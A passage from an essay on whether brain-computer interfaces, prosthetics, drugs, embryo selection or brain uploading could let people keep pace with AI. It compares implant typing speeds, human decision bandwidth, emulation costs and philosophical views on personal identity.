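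Tesla Mag reports that some Neuralink participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers, with each movement linked to a letter. Other implants decode attempted speech, which is usually faster. The table converts speeds into bits by counting five letters per word and one bit per letter. Live in the Future lists the three results from outside Neuralink, which all come from BrainGate, an American research consortium.

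| Method | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, imagined handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| BrainGate, imagined touch-typing (2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| BrainGate, attempted speech (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink, attempted speech, one participant (2026) | 75 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary conversation | 140 | 11.7 |

These conversions ignore error rates, which vary widely. The 2023 speech system got 23.8% of words wrong with a large vocabulary. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that the Neuralink participant reached 75 words a minute with a 5.8% error rate in the first week of use, but this was one person's early result.

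The best evidence of reliability comes from outside Neuralink. In June 2026, BrainGate researchers reported in *Nature Medicine* that a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, had used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. The implant decoded more than 99% of his words correctly without researchers present, according to *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability* by Paradromics, a company developing a rival implant.

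None of these systems is faster than ordinary conversation. As their developers intended, they have helped people who couldn't speak or type to communicate much more like everyone else. The proposals to merge with AI require people to go far beyond ordinary human ability.

### From trials to products

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its LINK trial. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) quotes the company as calling this the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States and saying it builds on work with more than 30 participants. A pivotal trial collects the main evidence on whether a device is safe and effective. Antena 3's *Neuralink a primit aprobare în SUA pentru un implant* (2026), which relays a report by Newsweek,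 stresses that the FDA has approved the trial but not the implant, and that a successful trial wouldn't automatically let Neuralink sell it.

LINK is for adults severely paralysed by ALS. They must have a reliable caregiver and little or no use of their hands, and should expect to take part for about 24 months, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). The FDA's review of a new brain implant could then take 12 to 18 months. If Neuralink applies only after its participants finish, it can't start selling the implant before the end of 2029. Even then, the approval would cover people with severe paralysis, and a company that wanted to operate on healthy people would have to justify the risk of surgery without any disability to relieve.

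The hardware can also fail in ways that a keyboard doesn't. In 2024, some threads pulled back from the brain of the first participant, Noland Arbaugh, within weeks of surgery, leaving fewer working electrodes. Neuralink changed how its software processed the signals and reported that his performance improved. Tesla Mag adds that after further fixes, the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse events linked to the device.

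Paradromics has also begun testing an implant in people at the University of Michigan, which aims to restore speech and computer control. A Chinese implant that helps people with limited movement control a robotic glove is already on sale, according to TechRadar's *Neuralink just got FDA approval to a launch a trial*.

### Reading from the brain and writing to it

All the speeds in the table are for reading from the brain, which means recording its activity and passing it to a computer. The user sees or hears the result in the ordinary way. A merger in which AI adds to what a person knows or thinks would also require writing to the brain, which means changing the activity of neurons, usually with small electric currents.

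Doctors already write to the brain in limited ways. Stimulators can interrupt epileptic seizures or reduce the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and some adjust the stimulation in response to the brain signals they record. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that such closed-loop systems, which both record from and stimulate the brain, will be among AI's most transformative uses within a decade. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes an experiment in which stimulation gave a user a sense of touch from a robotic arm and made the arm easier to control. These effects are valuable, but very different from adding knowledge, such as a tax code, to an accountant's memory.

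Jiang argues that nobody could simply upload a physical skill. A pianist's skill depends on their own hands, muscle control, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying the pianist's brain activity into someone with different hands wouldn't produce the same playing. Stimulation might help a learner notice errors and improve faster, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts into the brain. People need an implant least for facts, because they can look them up.

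Some developers hope to avoid surgery. Ball describes one option, electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. EEG is cheap and portable, but its signal is crude and it detects activity deep in the brain poorly. AI can extract a surprising amount of information from crude signals, and products already use EEG to monitor fatigue in people who operate heavy machinery. More precise methods, such as functional magnetic resonance imaging, need equipment that people cannot wear at work.

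Ultrasound is another possibility, and Altman has co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to develop it. Ultrasound could read brain activity by detecting changes in blood flow, which increases where neurons are active, and write to the brain by focusing sound waves to alter the activity of neurons deep inside it. But the skull weakens and distorts the sound, and blood flow takes a second or more to respond to neural activity. A computer might be able to infer from blood flow what sort of thing its user is trying to do, but the signal would be too slow for Buterin's exchange in milliseconds.

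### Ten bits per second

Musk's argument assumes that people have far more to communicate than their mouths and hands can transmit. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a billion. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that the lower figure is an average across activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. The higher figure is based on the eye's colour-sensitive cells, the cones. One eye has about six million cones, each transmitting about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion.

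The lower figure counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. In Jiang's example, pressing a different key counts, because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. A very fast typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 letters a second, which is about 10 bits per second.

If people can't decide what to do or say much faster than this, a wider channel would soon have no decisions left to transmit. Zheng and Meister half-jokingly say that typing through a Neuralink with an enormous number of electrodes might be about as fast as making a phone call. They use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling that the mind is much faster than that (Bownds, 2025).

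Much older experiments also suggest that choosing takes time in itself. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how Hick, in 1952, asked people to respond to one of several possible signals and varied the number of possibilities. The average reaction time followed

T = a + b log₂(N)

where N is the number of options and a and b are constants. Each doubling of the options added the same amount of time. If b is 0.15 seconds, a person gains about 7 bits per second from the choice. Hick assumed that the movement took equally long however many options there were, so the extra time came from deciding. An implant that bypasses the finger might reduce a, but it has no obvious way of reducing b.

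One reply is that the estimate is too low. Angle's response, *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by Paradromics, puts the limit on behaviour at less than 50 bits per second. Paradromics gives about 40 for transcribed speech. Much of the difference comes from how much of the text a listener can predict, since predictable words add less information. At 40 bits per second, speech would be more than three times as fast as P15's cursor, so current implants would have plenty of room to improve. But a limit of 50 would still be 20,000 times smaller than Musk's figure of one million. *The restless brain* also cites estimates of 100 bits per second or less for the bandwidth of conscious awareness.

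A better objection is that researchers have only measured people who were using their bodies. Jiang concedes that plans or meanings might form in the brain faster than anyone can express them, and that nobody knows how much faster. If people composed whole paragraphs in an instant and were then held up by having to speak them, an implant could help enormously. Jiang doubts that the difference is very large, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed. Some brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ in size by a factor of thousands, perhaps because their muscles work on similar timescales. This is suggestive, but evidence from animals without implants doesn't settle how fast a person could think with one.

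Better hardware alone can't settle the question. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, which is 10 to 20 times the rate in trials by BrainGate or Neuralink. It measured this by playing sounds to sheep and using software to identify the sounds from their brain activity. The result shows how much information the implant can get out of a brain, but not how fast someone could communicate through it, because the sheep were only listening.

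Jiang therefore separates three quantities: the capacity of the device, the brain states that software can identify, and the information that a person can select, confirm and endorse. Adding electrodes increases the device's capacity, and often the range of identifiable brain states, much more easily than it increases the information a person can endorse. A decoder may detect a word that the user is preparing to say, but also one that the user is reading silently or has decided not to say. Someone replying to a rude email may consider several answers before choosing the polite one. An implant that sends the first answer it detects communicates faster, but may send one the user would not have chosen. Waiting for confirmation prevents this, but the speed at which the user can decide then limits communication again.

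The best reply to Zheng and Meister may be that people don't need much bandwidth to stay in charge. Choosing one of 1,000 plans takes only about 10 bits, and chief executives direct large companies by talking and writing. This supports the hope that people can keep control, but it undermines the case for implants, because people can also send 10 bits by voice or keyboard, and the slow part is understanding the plans well enough to choose.

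An AI could also respond to signals that the user never confirms. Jiang mentions that high-bandwidth implants could detect error signals, emotions and shifts of attention. An assistant could detect that its user dislikes a plan before the user says so, and propose another. With enough practice, it might follow the user's wishes closely while asking few questions. But the assistant would then be making the decisions, using the user's reactions as data. The user would only influence them, as viewers influence what a television company broadcasts.

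### Seconds spent on each decision

Buterin's proposal depends more on delay than on bandwidth. Suppose a job requires a person to read something, think and answer ten times. Each decision takes 10 seconds, and the machine's own work takes another 10 seconds in total.

| Arrangement | Time for decisions | Machine time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a keyboard | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 110 seconds |
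| Person with an interface that saves 2 seconds per decision | 80 seconds | 10 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Machine alone | 0 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

The interface makes the team of person and machine about 22% faster, but the machine alone is still nine times as fast as the team. If machines then double their speed, the team's time falls from 90 seconds to 85, while the machine's falls from 10 to 5, making it 17 times as fast. The interface sends the person's answer in milliseconds, which saves the time it takes to type or speak, but the person still needs time to read and think.

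The person could make fewer decisions. Someone who only approves a plan at the start needs 20 seconds in total, or 18 with the interface. This is far more competitive, but it leaves the machine with nine of the ten decisions and gives up most of Buterin's safety benefit, which came from human feedback at each step.

Speed doesn't always decide who wins. If the job is to choose a site for a factory that takes two years to build, an extra 80 seconds doesn't matter, and a person's judgment may prevent an expensive mistake. But the 20 seconds that the interface saves don't matter either. The interface matters most where people decide quickly and spend much of their time on the movement that follows, as in some video games. Musk predicted in 2024 that someone with a Neuralink implant would outperform a professional gamer within a year or two because of faster reactions, but a program playing by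 itself wouldn't have to wait for a person to decide.

A faster interface could still keep human checks worth their cost for longer. If an accountant can check a tax file in 20% less time, each check costs 20% less, and the firm may keep the accountant a little longer. But in the earlier tax example, the value of a check fell by 90% when the program's error rate dropped from 2% to 0.2%. To offset that, an interface would have to cut the cost of checking by 90% too, which it can't do while most of the cost is thinking time.

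### Calling an agent by thought

In October 2026, Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man with ALS who can no longer move or speak unaided. He is taking part in VOICE, the company's trial of a speech implant. One of the eight features they prototyped there lets him think the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI, then controls the computer to carry out the task. Another feature lets him make phone calls in a voice generated from his brain activity, and he used it to joke with his wife. Tesla Mag notes that Neuralink's account includes no figures for the speed or accuracy of these features.

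The agent gives this man back some control over his life, because he can get things done on a computer without asking his wife, who is also his caregiver. He decides what he wants done, and Grok chooses which programs to open and what to click on. Neuralink presents the feature as a first example of what a faster link between brain and machine could make possible. But a healthy person can already do much the same by speaking to an agent on a phone, and the implant doesn't make the agent any more a part of the person than the phone does.

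Before Brad Smith became the first person with ALS to receive a Neuralink implant, he communicated through a computer that tracked his eyes and worked best in dark rooms, according to ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice*. He now uses Grok to help him write. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* reports that Grok suggests things for him to say in conversation and drafted some of the replies he posted online. Eran Klein, a neurologist who studies the ethics of brain implants, describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy in this kind of communication.

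The gain in speed can be very large because the AI supplies most of the information. A user who picks one of four drafts supplies two bits, less than 1% of the about 250 bits in a 50-word draft. This may be harmless if the draft contains what the user would have written anyway, and someone who writes slowly might otherwise say nothing. But if the user picks the least bad of four opinions they didn't form themselves, the message arrives sooner without expressing their view any better. A faster implant wouldn't help unless the user also had time to reject all four drafts.

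As AI agents get better at guessing what their users want, users have to tell them less. Booking a holiday through a website might take a hundred clicks, but a capable agent could do it from one sentence. A ten-word request takes eight seconds at 75 words a minute, so a faster implant could save at most eight seconds. Progress in AI therefore reduces the need for a fast connection when people give instructions. Checking that the agent has booked the right holiday still takes as long as reading the itinerary.

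## Prosthetics, drugs, genetic selection and uploading

A faster link to a computer leaves a person's own memory, attention and reasoning unchanged. Other kinds of augmentation would change the body or the brain. Whether they could keep people in their roles depends on which functions they improve, by how much and how soon, and on whether the gains would keep growing as AI improves.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where the aim is to restore normal function. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) defines an enhancement as something that improves part of a person beyond its normal healthy state, or adds a new capacity such as a magnetic sense. A treatment that lets an injured accountant return to work is valuable, but it gives the accountant no advantage over software that already outperforms healthy accountants.

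### Limbs, senses and exoskeletons

Artificial legs let people walk again, and cochlear implants let many deaf people follow speech by stimulating the auditory nerve. Most users still walk or hear less well than people with healthy legs or ears. Exceeding normal ability is easier for a narrow purpose. A carbon-fibre running blade can work very well on a track, though it is awkward to stand still on. Healthy people who want to see heat or hear ultrasound can carry a detector, so they have little reason to replace an eye or an ear.

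An exoskeleton is a frame with springs or motors that supports the wearer's body, for example when lifting boxes. It can make a healthy worker stronger than normal, but forklifts have long been able to lift more than a person can. Warehouses still employ people for their eyesight, dexterity and knowledge of where each box should go. Once robots match those abilities, firms will have no reason to put a person inside the frame. Better motors, batteries and control software improve robots as well as exoskeletons.

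### Memory prostheses

A memory prosthesis records some of the activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps turn experiences into memories. It then stimulates neurons in a pattern that should help the brain store what the person is seeing. The review *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls such devices still largely exploratory, because scientists don't fully understand how human memory works.

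The first human trial had eight patients with epilepsy or a brain injury. They saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. A computer model of each patient's hippocampus chose the stimulation. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, performance improved by about 35%, but researchers don't yet know whether the effect holds in larger groups or on other tasks.

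Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried to strengthen memories of particular kinds of things. Their 14 patients already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. The researchers recorded neurons while each patient looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. From these recordings they derived a fixed four-second pattern for each category and patient, leaving out whatever the categories had in common. In a later session they stimulated the hippocampus with the matching pattern as each picture appeared, then tested whether the patient recognised the pictures among new ones.

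Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category. Improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one, so stimulation improved memory in roughly 15% of combinations and worsened it in roughly 8%. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, memory changed in 37.9% of combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

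Seven of the 14 patients had intact memory, and they accounted for hardly any of the improvement. The trial supports memory prostheses as a treatment but gives little reason to expect them to help healthy people. Roeder and colleagues also say the patterns they derived were not very accurate. A paragraph of tax law would need a far more complex pattern than "animal" does.

Even a perfect memory prosthesis would improve a function in which computers have been ahead for decades. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* argues that when damage is so severe that too little of the network survives, a true prosthesis must replace the output of the hippocampus. Such a device would automate a brain function rather than augment it.

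### Drugs and brain stimulation

Anyone who proposes to improve a healthy brain has to explain why, if the change is beneficial, people haven't already evolved that way. Bostrom and Sandberg call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, people may want something other than survival and reproduction, or evolution may have been unable to produce the change.

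Mental energy is an example of changed conditions. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, which was hard to supply when food was scarce. Many people today would happily burn more calories for a more active mind. Caffeine and modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, are less clear cases. They let people sleep less, but sleep does more than save energy, so losing it may do harm that a short test wouldn't detect.

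Changing one function can also affect another. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes mice with extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. They learned better than ordinary mice but were more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person with the same change could offset the added sensitivity with a second genetic change that dulls pain, but admits that such combinations soon become complicated.

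Psychologists usually express the effects of drugs in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ. An effect of 0.2, which they conventionally call small, would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 58th on the ability tested. That might matter in an exam, but it would matter less in a job where attention is one function among many. Next year's dose would also give the same boost as today's, while the competing software would have improved.

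Electrical stimulation of the brain has a mixed record. *Integrating neural decoding* reports that high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus often impairs memory when the stimulation doesn't respond to the patient's brain activity. Healthy people can use devices that pass a weak current through the scalp, which avoids surgery but can't target particular neurons. Studies conflict on whether these devices improve thinking.

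### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors often create several embryos and transfer one. Parents could use a genetic test to choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. The expected gain in IQ points is approximately

G = 15 × √(v/2) × Eₙ

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores, and v is the share of the variance in IQ between people that the test predicts. The formula halves v because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people. The best of n random draws lies, on average, Eₙ standard deviations above the mean. Eₙ is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100.

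| Share of IQ differences predicted | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 points | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 33% | 3.4 points | 9.4 points | 15.3 points |
| 44% | 4.0 points | 10.8 points | 17.6 points |

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimates that common genetic variants account for at least 33% of the differences in scores on existing intelligence tests, and at least 44% with better tests. It estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by at most about 9 points. A real genetic test would achieve less, because researchers have to estimate thousands of tiny genetic effects from limited samples. Some embryos also fail to develop after transfer, and parents who select against disease as well give up some of the IQ gain.

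Each additional embryo adds less to the gain from selection. Going from 10 to 100 embryos raises the gain by only 63%, and hardly any couple has 100. A comment under *Shulman and Bostrom, Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* mentions a proposal to obtain large numbers by bringing immature embryos to viability, but the commenter doubts recent reports of progress because similar announcements appeared more than ten years earlier.

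The delay is a bigger obstacle. A child conceived in early 2027 would start work at 22 in about 2049. Even if computing power doubled only every two years, it would increase roughly 2,000-fold by then. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. Selection over several generations could produce much larger gains, but five generations take more than a century.

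Pearce hopes to escape this delay by changing the genes of adults. In his scenario, people use AI to design genetic changes, become more intelligent, and then design better ones. AI could speed up the design, but Pearce acknowledges that long-term trials in people would take decades. Faster computers wouldn't shorten those trials, because researchers would still have to wait for the participants to age. He also concedes that software has the advantage of being easy to copy, edit and test.

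*Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (Walker, 2008) proposes adding neurons to the brains of healthy adults. Surgeons had already implanted fetal tissue in seven patients with Huntington's disease, which destroys brain cells. One patient died of an unrelated cause 18 months later, and an autopsy showed that the new tissue had become part of the brain. This makes the proposal conceivable, but the operation was meant to repair damage, and Walker accepts that adding neurons to a healthy brain might make no difference or even reduce intelligence.

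### Governing AI without matching it

People might benefit from biological enhancement even if it never made them as capable as AI. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft without being able to fly it. Similarly, people could govern AI without matching its abilities, but they would need to notice misleading evidence, understand competing advice and foresee the effects of a rule. Slightly more capable officials, scientists and voters might do this better, and they could also use AI advisers.

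A small rise in average IQ can also greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If scores follow a bell curve and a whole generation gained 9 points, about six times as many people would score above 145. A gain of 3 points would nearly double their number. Shulman and Bostrom call human ability a major input to scientific progress, so a few thousand more exceptional researchers could matter a great deal for AI safety.

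But this would require almost every couple to use IVF. If one couple in ten did, the average for the generation would rise by 0.9 points. The extra researchers might also make AI more powerful rather than safer, and intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives. Pearce regards humanity's evolved aggression as a greater danger than AI, so he would change temperament too.

If the important decisions about AI are made in the next ten years, embryo selection will come too late to affect them, because the people who will make them have already been born. It could affect them only if governments slowed AI for decades, and people with today's abilities would have to arrange that slowdown.

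### How far brain emulation has come

Uploading would depend on whole-brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which reproduces only the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

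Scanning slices of a preserved brain, as Bostrom describes, produces a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, called synapses. Software traces the neurons, and people have to correct its mistakes. To build an emulation, researchers also need recordings from living brains.

Researchers have made the most progress mapping the brains of fruit flies. A map of a female fly's brain, published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of a male's brain and central nervous system. This map has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

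In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, explains how much of this came from a real fly. The model's wiring and the number of contacts between neurons come from a map of a real fly's brain. Another program predicted which chemical each synapse uses. All the model's neurons have the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for every cell. When researchers tested the model's predictions by activating neurons in living flies, some were right and others wrong.

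A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a female fly's brain. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts the cost of mapping small brains at about $100 per neuron, down from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm in the 1980s. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Correcting the tracing of one fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours, though new software from Google may cut this work about 80-fold.

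Recording neural activity is further behind. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain, and the best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* cover about half of its 302 neurons. Computing power is a smaller problem. A Chinese team has run a simplified model with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, although the model took about ten hours to reproduce five minutes of brain activity.

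Schons's optimistic dates for brain emulation are the mid-2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human. A more cautious estimate puts human emulation 20 to 50 years later. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation probably a few decades away. A neuroscientist quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* would be shocked to see uploading work within a century.

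Early predicted dates for brain emulation deserve some suspicion. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Even a working emulation wouldn't necessarily be an upload. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would be generic rather than copies of a particular person.

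AI could bring these dates forward. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that uploading would still take at least about a year after human-level AI arrives. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain. They would also have to learn how synapses change over hours and days, which most current models leave out. An upload with fixed synapses couldn't form new memories, and one whose synapses changed by slightly wrong rules might behave like someone on a powerful drug. On this schedule, uploading could arrive well before the 2040s, but human-level AI would already exist by then, so uploading would come too late to help people compete with it from the start.

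### Why uploading is different

Prosthetics, drugs and genetic selection leave a person with one body, one working day and one career. An upload could in principle run faster than a brain, work around the clock and copy itself. Uploading is the only one of the four routes whose gains could grow with computing power, as AI's do.

The first uploads would get little of this benefit. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $40,000 an hour. An upload might run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of its thinking would cost at least $8,000, compared with $200 for a senior human professional. Running at ten times human speed would leave too little time for the calculations, because the model has to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second and all the processors must finish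 one step before starting the next. All the AI processors expected to exist at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 uploads.

These are rough estimates made with the help of an AI model. Hardware will improve, and if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of an hour of an upload's thinking would fall from $8,000 to $200 in about 11 years. But AI models run on the same processors and would get cheaper too. They also don't have to reproduce the parts of a brain that control digestion or balance.

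The upload would then face competition from edited copies of itself, like the ems that Alexander describes. One way to make a cheaper copy is distillation, training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The essay cites an estimate that the brain's cognitive work may require about 10¹⁵ operations per second, while a detailed emulation would need 300 to 1,000 times as many. If distillation closed that gap and costs fell in proportion, an hour of emulation that had cost $40,000 would cost $40 to $133.

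Nobody knows whether a distilled copy of a mind would behave like the original for more than a few seconds. But if a distilled copy can prepare tax returns, the complete upload is in the same position as Bostrom's hobbyists. Biological people may also lose their jobs, but nobody can replace them with a thousand distilled copies of themselves.

### The routes compared

The dates for uploading assume that human researchers continue to do most of the work.

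| Route | Function improved | Size of the gain | When | Would it keep pace with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial limbs and senses | Movement, hearing, sight | Usually up to normal or less | In use now | No; robots gain from the same advances |
| Exoskeletons | Strength, endurance | Beyond normal for some physical tasks | In use now | No, for the same reason |
| Memory prostheses | Forming memories | About 35% on one task in eight patients; little sign of benefit for healthy memory | Experimental | Unlikely; progress depends on surgery and trials |
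| Stimulant drugs | Wakefulness, attention | Temporary | In use now | No; the effect doesn't accumulate |
| Embryo selection | General cognitive ability | At most about 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos | More than 20 years from conception to first job | No; each round takes a generation |
| Uploading | Potentially all mental functions, plus speed and copying | None yet | Late 2040s at the earliest, perhaps the 2090s | Possibly, but edited copies and AI would gain too |

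## Would an augmented person still be recognisable?

Uploading might let people gain as much from faster computers as AI does, but it would also change them more than any other augmentation. An augmented person could become unrecognisable in three ways. A different individual might replace them. They might remain the same individual but have concerns and a way of life that nobody today would call human. Or they might remain an ordinary human, attached to a machine that does all the work.

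These outcomes can come apart, as three imaginary accountants illustrate.

| Case | Same individual? | Human concerns and way of life? | Does the human part do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scanner makes an exact living copy of the accountant, who then goes home | No, the copy is someone else | Yes | Yes |
| Over 300 years of upgrades, the accountant loses all interest in sleep, friends and family | Arguably yes | No | Yes |
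| An implanted AI prepares every tax return while the accountant thinks about lunch | Yes | Yes | No |

### Staying the same individual

Augmentation benefits a person only if that person survives it. Schneider (2008) therefore asks in *Future Minds* what a person could lose and still survive. An espresso machine, for example, is still the same machine when it is off, but not after it has melted. A thing's essential properties are the features it can't lose without ceasing to exist, and philosophers disagree about which ones people have.

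On the psychological continuity view, a person survives if someone later inherits their memories, beliefs, intentions and character. On the bodily view, a person survives only if the same living body, or at least the same brain, continues. Others believe that people survive as souls, or that there is no self to survive.

Memory alone can't make someone the same person over time. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be an officer who captures an enemy flag, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If being the same person depended only on memory, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy, which is a contradiction.

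Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the modern debate, distinguished connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering the flogging, and comes in degrees. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of strong links, so it holds between the boy and the general.

The two relations can give very different results for gradual augmentation. Suppose upgrades preserve 95% of someone's memories, tastes and aims each year, and nothing lost returns. Continuity is unbroken because each year follows smoothly from the last, but after 50 years only about 8% of the original memories, tastes and aims remain. Gradual change can therefore preserve the individual but little of what they cared about.

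Copying is a harder case for the psychological view. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour that could kill him at any moment, so he pays a company to scan his brain and load the pattern into an android. He expects to wake up as the android, but he is still in the scanner when a doctor tells him to come out. The android gets his possessions and legal identity, and Jake goes to spend the rest of his life on the moon.

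Both the android and the man on the moon are psychologically continuous with the man who entered the scanner, but one person can't be two. Schneider rejects the possible reply that continuity preserves a person only if there is a single successor. She argues that if the android isn't Jake while Jake is alive, destroying Jake during the scan wouldn't have made it Jake, because who the android is can't depend on whether someone else lives or dies. She concludes that uploading would produce a replacement.

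Parfit imagined a similar case, in which surgeons transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with the original person's memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, most people would say that the patient had survived. The patient can't be identical to both people, but a second successful transplant can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological continuity and connectedness, whether or not these amount to identity.

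By this reasoning, Jake has much less to fear. The android will remember his childhood and pursue his plans, and Parfit thought having such a replica was about as good as ordinary survival. Jake doesn't find this consoling, since he still expects to die on the moon. On Parfit's view, the edited uploads that Alexander expects employers to create would be partial survivors of the original person, with less surviving after every edit.

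Replacing the brain gradually avoids creating two Jakes. Schneider imagines a doctor who replaces 1% of a patient's neurons at each visit with silicon ones that perform the same computations. After 100 visits, none of the original brain is left. On the psychological view, the patient survives, assuming that experience continues too. If a person must have their biological brain to survive, the first visit is harmless, but the patient no longer exists by the hundredth. Schneider asks whether the patient would cease to exist at 15% or 75% replacement, and says any choice seems arbitrary (quoted in TNW, 2019).

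Schneider also uses this case against the psychological view. The final brain consists entirely of new matter, like a copy's, so she thinks it too must belong to a replica. But people do go bald even though no single hair marks the change, so the lack of a sharp line doesn't refute either view. The comparison with copying is also doubtful, because the patient's brain never leaves the skull and no second patient appears. In the *Nautilus* extract, Schneider considers requiring an unbroken path through space and time as well as the right pattern. That would rule out Jake's scan but could allow the 100 visits. Even so, *Artificial You*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, notes that the amended view provides no principled line between uploading and minor gradual enhancements.

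A brain-linked AI is the easiest case if it leaves the brain intact. The body and memories continue, so neither view implies that the person dies when the device is switched on. The risk grows as the device takes over functions and brain tissue is lost. In a newspaper article that Futurism quotes, Schneider warned that merging with AI could amount to "suicide for the human mind".

No experiment is likely to settle whether an augmented person is still the same person. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, point out that an upload would probably believe it was the original person, because it would have the same memories. They advise people to use AI to supplement healthy brain tissue but not to replace it. They also want regulators to make sellers of such enhancements explain the debate about identity, as drug companies must explain medical risks.

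External devices might even strengthen someone's identity. Turner and Schneider describe a camera worn round the neck that takes pictures throughout the day. The pictures can remind the user of events they would otherwise forget, which adds to psychological continuity. On a narrative view of identity, however, people also have to make sense of their lives as a story. If software arranges the pictures into a story, the user may end up with an account of their life that they did not compose themselves.

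Bostrom responds to worries about identity by arguing that people already survive an enormous transformation when they grow up. Adults have far greater mental capacities than infants and remember almost nothing of being one, but nobody thinks that growing up is bad for a child. A standard strict enough to count every radical enhancement as death would also count growing up as death. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest when changes are gradual, add abilities without removing old ones, and preserve memories and relationships. The person should also choose each step freely.

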